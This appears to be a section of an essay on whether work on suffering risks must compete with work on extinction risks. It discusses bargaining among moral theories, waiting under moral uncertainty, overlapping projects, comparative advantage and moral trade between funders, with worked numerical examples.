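Dividing resources among moral theories in proportion to one's credence in each can be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. Both theories rank buying mosquito nets above achieving nothing, so she should spend all her savings on nets.

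They therefore treat the proportional split as a starting point for trade. Each view has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the money and can make deals with the others. They predict the deal using a solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each measured from what that side would get without a deal. Multiplying all the values one side assigns to outcomes by a thousand doesn't change which outcome is selected, so the views don't need a common unit.

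The donor's two views could make such a deal. Suppose an AI safety project raises the chance of survival 95% as much as pandemic work and cuts expected suffering half as much as s-risk work. On the scale in the table, with happiness fixed at 1, the $900 and $100 split is worth about 89 if N is 1 and −710 if N is 1,000. Giving everything to the AI project is worth about 95 and −355, respectively. Both representatives prefer it, and Nash's solution gives it the full $1,000. So the suffering-focused view can affect her whole gift even at 10% credence, if she can find a project that reduces expected suffering and does nearly as much for survival as pandemic work.

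Careers are hard to divide, and some choices can't be divided at all. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share, and let the representatives make deals before the draw. The donor could then hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it. One of the three authors finds actually randomising plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

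The scope of the bargain can change its result. In a case by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, under which the choice about money matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the choice about killing matters much more. If her representatives for the two theories negotiate over both choices together, each gets its way on the choice it cares about more, so she refuses to kill and funds extinction prevention. If they negotiate each choice separately, neither has anything to trade, and both choices are a coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any scope short of a plan for one's whole life seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the bargain should cover whatever plans a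 person is able to decide on now. A donor can apply this answer because she can usually plan this year's gifts together, even though she can't plan the next forty years of her life.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge a further problem with parliaments that vote. If three views are equally likely, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The donor's choice then depends on which pair of options she happens to face. Newberry and Ord think a problem like this is almost unavoidable for any rule that isn't fanatical.

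### Should she wait?

In the LessWrong discussion where Christiano made his guesses, Wei Dai argued for leaving such questions open. Christiano had asked whether someone focused on suffering should want there to be more advanced civilisations that hate suffering. Such civilisations might prevent a great deal of suffering, but their hatred of it also gives others a reason to use it as a threat against them. Dai saw no point in trying to answer before people know much more about ethics and decision theory (the study of rational choice), because an answer given now would very likely be wrong. He wanted to keep civilisation going until people, or a well-designed AI system, could answer correctly and act on the result. He also asked why, if it will be too late to change course by then, it isn't too late already.

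Christiano accepted that even modest moral uncertainty could easily justify waiting. But he didn't think the argument works for someone committed to a suffering-focused view. Such a person would prefer the average civilisation not to exist, so for her, keeping one going while its members think is already bad. Dai replied that civilisations that hate suffering might just as plausibly reduce it overall, and that he would wait for a clearer answer even if he cared only about suffering.

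Christiano is right that commitment removes the moral reason for waiting. That leaves only the factual reason, which is weaker because a committed person also has to ask how much suffering to expect in the meantime. The donor with a 10% credence isn't committed, so Christiano's concession applies to her. Althaus and Gloor go further, saying that moral uncertainty gives even people who care strongly about reducing suffering a reason to welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

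She could also wait before giving her own money. Suppose she saves the $1,000 for a year and settles on one of her two views by then, though few people settle a question like this so quickly. If she settles on N = 1, she can give everything to pandemic work, which is worth 99 by that view, compared with 89 for splitting the money today. If she settles on N = 1,000, she can give everything to s-risk work, which is worth 1,000, compared with −710 for the split. Waiting is therefore better under either view, unless the delay reduces what her money can do by too much. If she settles on N = 1, a reduction of about 10% would cancel the gain.

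Advice to wait isn't neutral. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people who sympathise with suffering-focused ethics have a reason to get others to take a position now, while people who expect good futures have a reason to urge caution about population ethics. Waiting also makes sense only for people who would trust their later judgement, which they wouldn't if they saw changes in their values as drift rather than learning. Christiano had the impression, partly second-hand, that some suffering-focused people see such changes that way.

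## Must work on suffering risks come at the expense of other causes?

The calculations about the donor's $1,000 are based on the assumption that pandemic work loses whatever she gives to s-risk work. That is true of one person's gift, because she can't spend the same dollar twice, but it is often false for a whole field. One project can reduce both dangers, researchers can sometimes make a small change to an existing project with little extra money or effort, some supporters of s-risk work would never have given to pandemic work, and anyone can use a published finding. But people who like a cause tend to overestimate how much it does for other causes, so each of these claims needs checking.

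### Work that serves both aims

The most obvious overlap is in preventing large conflicts. Baumann (2020) argues in *Common ground for longtermists* that a war between great powers would make extinction or collapse more likely, and he considers conflict a key risk factor for s-risks too. He also expects nearly all longtermists to want safeguards against a permanent dictatorship, especially under a malevolent leader, and more caution about powerful new technologies. He leaves open how much anyone can do to improve political systems.

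In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus accepts that promoting international cooperation probably reduces both extinction risks and s-risks. But he finds it implausible that any one intervention would be the most cost-effective for both.

The forum essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* explains why such a coincidence is rare. In its example, Oliver has argued that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. Even when two qualities are correlated, the top performer on one is seldom the top performer on the other. The tennis players with the fastest serves aren't the best players, partly because other skills matter and training for one skill takes time from the others. If 100 projects had unrelated scores for survival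 and for s-risks, there would be a 1% chance that the same project ranked first on both. A correlation raises that chance, but usually not by enough to make Oliver's claim believable.

The essay also suggests a test. Someone who takes a new consideration seriously should usually change something. A peace-building charity that decides s-risks matter, for example, might pay more attention to countries that are developing advanced AI, or to disputes in which one side threatens cruelty. If its list of projects stays the same and only its fundraising letter changes, the benefit for s-risks is probably wishful thinking.

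Checks on malevolent leaders pass this test only in part. A ruler who is both reckless and cruel threatens survival and makes s-risks more likely, so keeping him from power reduces both dangers. But a party that screens candidates for recklessness could let through a patient sadist, who might never start a nuclear war but might increase s-risks more.

In the LessWrong discussion where Christiano made his guesses, Wei Dai said he had never seen the two kinds of work as very different. He thought preventing astronomical suffering would probably require an aligned AI system that could settle space and stop suffering wherever it arose, so alignment researchers were already doing most of what was needed. He added that, with more people now working on existential risk, it might make sense to split off some work specific to s-risks. That seems right, since a larger field has enough people to do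 specialized work as well as the work that everyone needs.

### Shared risk factors and proxies

Some recent writing on s-risks borrows the idea of a risk factor from medicine. A doctor doesn't need to know which disease a smoker will get before advising him to stop. Similarly, people can try to reduce the conditions that make many s-risks more likely, such as severe conflict or sadism among the powerful, even if they can't predict how an s-risk would happen.

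These factors may make one another worse. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 under a sadistic ruler, 1 in 10,000 during an arms race, and 1 in 100 when both happen together. Most of the danger then lies in the combination, and it makes sense to keep every factor reasonably low instead of spending everything on eliminating one. This supports shared work, because people with other aims are already trying to reduce several of the same factors. But the compounding is only a plausible guess, since nobody has observed an s-risk.

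A proxy is something that people can observe and work on in place of a distant goal. A "common-ground" proxy is one that many people already want for their own reasons, such as a greater ability to settle disputes by compromise. Someone working on such a proxy can seldom tell whether she has reduced an s-risk, but she may be able to tell whether two AI companies have signed an agreement. She also doesn't have to persuade her partners to care about s-risks before they will help.

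The danger is that the proxy replaces the goal. A coach who wants a fast relay team should time the runners, not measure how far they can throw, even if the two abilities are correlated. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* allows an exception when the goal is so hard to estimate that the proxy is the better guide. Reducing s-risks may well be such a goal. Even then, a funder needs a reason to think her proxy is better than the others, and it is a bad sign if that proxy is what she was already funding.

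### Small changes and near ties

Some progress on s-risks may cost very little because another project has already paid for most of the work. Suppose a team that tests language models for deception could add tests for spite. It already has the models, computers and staff, so the extra tests cost $2,000, while a separate s-risk group would need $100,000 to run them. The added tests are fifty times cheaper, so on Christiano's guesses the break-even N falls from 999 to 19.

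Such a saving is real only if somebody acts on the results. It also disappears if the team's leader has to spend two months learning a new subject, because her salary and the delay to the main project offset it.

Mild concern can also change which project a donor funds within the same cause. Suppose the donor is choosing between two AI safety charities. The first does slightly more per dollar to prevent extinction, but the second also reduces s-risks by as much per dollar as a specialist charity would. With an N of 1, she should choose the second if it is less than 0.2% worse at preventing extinction, and with an N of 100, if it is less than about 10% worse. Those percentages were too small to justify giving to the specialist, but here she gets the s-risk work along with nearly as much extinction prevention.

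Nobody can estimate a charity's effect to within 0.2%. But if two charities look equal on a donor's best estimate, she still has to choose, and a weak reason, such as slight concern for s-risks, is better than a coin toss. The same goes for a researcher with two similar job offers, or a grant-maker with one place left and two good applicants. The donor should not talk herself into seeing a tie, though. If the s-risk charity looked 30% worse last week and now looks equal, and she has learned nothing new about it, her concern for s-risks has probably distorted her estimate.

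### Money and people from elsewhere

A cause loses only the money it would otherwise have received. Suppose a new s-risk charity raises $100,000, of which $60,000 would have gone to animal charities, $30,000 to donors' own spending, and $10,000 to pandemic work. Pandemic work then loses $10,000, a tenth of the amount raised. For someone who cares only about the long-term future and accepts Christiano's guesses, the fundraising does more good than harm if N is above 99, whereas N would have to be above 999 if all the money had come from pandemic work. Animal charities still lose $60,000, which matters a great deal to anyone who values their work.

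Donors' past gifts give some indication of whether their money would otherwise have gone to other causes, though fundraisers would like to believe that none of it would. A person who has supported animal sanctuaries for ten years probably wasn't about to fund vaccine research, but someone who gives after a talk at an AI safety conference may well have been about to fund AI safety. Staff also differ in what they would otherwise have done. Lukas Gloor says that he and others started working on s-risks because of their moral views, and not because s-risks seemed especially likely or easy to prevent. Many of them would presumably not have devoted their careers to preventing extinction. A machine-learning engineer with offers from an s-risk group and an alignment group is more likely to have done so.

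### Research that anyone can use

One group can use a forecast of how AI might develop without making it less available to others. Baumann therefore says that longtermists' shared goals include research on plausible futures and on how to compare causes.

Research of this kind can go unfunded even when both sides want it. Suppose a study of how AI systems might come to threaten one another costs $200,000 and is worth $150,000 to an s-risk group and $150,000 to an alignment group. Neither would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, they would get $300,000 of value for $200,000. But each also has a reason to wait and hope that the other will pay.

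A study is useful to both groups if each can name a decision that the findings might change. If the alignment group would train its models in the same way whatever the study found, the findings are of no use to it, even if they are free and its staff enjoy reading them. Even when both groups can use the findings, writing the study takes time that its author could have spent on other work.

### Should alignment researchers do it?

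Gloor argues that some alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks from AI. He thinks the most promising measures often depend on how developers build and train AI systems, which s-risk researchers have not historically specialised in. Shaping an AI system's goals is also one of the few ways to influence the distant future, since those goals may last. He suggests, for example, keeping spiteful or otherwise antisocial motives out of AI systems and training early systems not to reason about distant superintelligences.

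He doesn't think ordinary alignment work already covers s-risks. A researcher who expects alignment to fail can still try to ensure that the failed system has no cruel goals. Because alignment may reduce some s-risks and increase others, he recommends combining it with measures aimed directly at s-risks, so that the combination reduces them overall.

Someone can be better at a task without having a comparative advantage in it. Suppose an alignment researcher can solve 12 alignment problems or 6 s-risk problems in a year, while an s-risk specialist can solve 2 alignment problems or 4 s-risk problems. The alignment researcher is better at both, but she gives up two alignment problems for each s-risk problem she solves, while the specialist gives up only half of one, so he should do the s-risk work. Gloor's argument needs cases where the alignment researcher gives up less alignment work per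 s-risk problem than the specialist does. Such cases probably exist. For example, during her normal work she might notice a dangerous side effect of a training method that an outsider would never see.

His request fits those cases. He mainly wants researchers who already think about the big picture to watch for promising measures and get in touch if they have ideas, and he accepts that it may be too early for much more. This takes little effort. Moving to the work full-time would need a stronger case, and the case may have weakened since the Center on Long-Term Risk began its own experiments on language models.

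### Christiano's compromise

Christiano proposed a broader division of labour in which everyone would spend a bit of time thinking about s-risks and take the easy gains. In return, people focused on suffering would do fewer things that tend to lead to the world's destruction. Gloor replied that he supported the compromise and agreed, with a smiley, not to destroy the world.

Christiano also had a strategic reason for people without suffering-focused views to do some of the research on s-risks. If only suffering-focused people will do it, those who want it done have an incentive to spread suffering-focused views, which Christiano considered relatively bad for people who give happiness more weight. That incentive weakens when others do some of the research.

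It is probably better for a few people to specialize in suffering risks than for everyone to spend a little time on them. If the roughly 1,000 people in AI alignment and control each gave the subject 1% of their time, the total would equal ten full-time researchers, twice the full-time staff of the Center for Reducing Suffering. But they would spend most of that time catching up. Ten people working full-time, or one person in each large team who follows the subject for their colleagues, would achieve far more in about the same total time.

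### How moral trade works

Christiano's proposal is an example of the trades described in *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), which are made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both like, and each thinks the world is better for it.

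Parties can gain from compromise even if their plans aren't equal and opposite. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a hypothetical contest for control of the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Each side has a 50% chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care most about diversity and large animals, while most of the suffering may be in insects. A settlement that removes much of the suffering and keeps what the ecologists value most could be worth 60 to each side.

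Suppose one funder cares only about survival and another only about s-risks, and each has one grant to make. The best survival project scores 10 for survival and nothing for s-risks. The best s-risk project scores the reverse. A joint project, perhaps on preventing war between AI systems, scores 7 for each. The table gives the survival total first and the s-risk total second.

| | S-risk funder backs the s-risk project | S-risk funder backs the joint project |
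|---|---|---|
| Survival funder backs the survival project | 10 and 10 | 17 and 7 |
| Survival funder backs the joint project | 7 and 17 | 14 and 14 |

If the two sides work separately, each gets 10. If both back the joint project, each gets 14, although it is not the best project for either side. So even if Althaus is right that no intervention is optimal for both aims, the two sides can still gain by working together.

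The joint project doesn't have to suit both funders equally well. Suppose it scores 8 for survival and 4 for s-risks. If both funders gave it their grants, the totals would be 16 and 8, and the s-risk funder would refuse because funding the s-risk project alone would produce 10. But if the survival funder moves half of her grant to the s-risk project, the totals are 12 and 11, and both funders do better than the 10 each would get alone. Ord calls such a transfer a side payment. Side payments make a deal possible whenever the joint project's two scores, as percentages of the best available for each aim, add up to more than 100. If it scored 45% for each aim, the funders should fund separate projects.

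Some people have no reason to compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a mind twice as large is four times as valuable. She would prefer an even chance of controlling all the resources to the certainty of controlling half, because half the resources would give her only a quarter of the value.

### Can the parties trust each other?

The table also shows why such deals can collapse. Once the s-risk funder has paid for the joint project, the survival funder can get 17 instead of 14 by breaking her promise. Ord notes that this is a special problem for consequentialists. Under most forms of consequentialism, she should break the deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't harm her reputation.

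People who expect to deal with each other every year have a reason to keep their promises, and they can check one another's receipts. They can also put money in escrow with a third party and lose it if they break the agreement. Even so, organised moral trade is rare. Before the 2012 American presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

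Proof that people kept a deal can't show what they would have done without it. Ord calls confidence about this "counterfactual trust", and it is the weak point in Christiano's compromise. Gloor and most other writers on s-risks already reject causing extinction, for reasons unrelated to any bargain. If they would have protected humanity's survival anyway, the other side is making concessions for something it already has. If it makes concessions only to people who seem dangerous, it gives others a reason to seem dangerous. Christiano saw a version of this problem and advised trading with the position that a reasonable suffering-focused person who makes no threats would hold, regardless of what the actual negotiators want. The compromise then resembles a habit of mutual consideration more than a purchase, so it is harder to exploit, though also harder to enforce.

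### Who ends up with the joint project?

Tomasik points out that the terms of a bargain depend on each side's power. Each side's demands are limited by what it would get without a deal, and the larger cause usually has less to lose by walking away. A joint institute might begin with research that scores 7 for both survival and s-risks. If nearly all its money comes from donors who care about survival, its directors will keep choosing the topics those donors like, and after five years its work might score 9 for survival and 2 for s-risks. Two grants would then produce only 4 for s-risks, less than half of what the s-risk funder could have achieved alone.

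This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The s-risk funder can reduce the danger by reserving part of the budget for s-risks, assessing that part separately, and making her grant renewable each year so that she can leave. Tomasik adds that a small movement that expects to grow shouldn't settle early for too little, though one that overestimates its prospects could wait too long and get less.

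Joint work also takes time from people who have little to spare. The two main s-risk organisations have about 24 staff between them. If four of those people can lead a project and each spends one day a week on joint work, the field loses most of one leader's working week. A larger budget can't replace that time quickly, because project leaders take years to train. A partner in a large field can spare a senior person more easily, so an offer to collaborate helps an s-risk group much more if the partner also provides someone to run the project.
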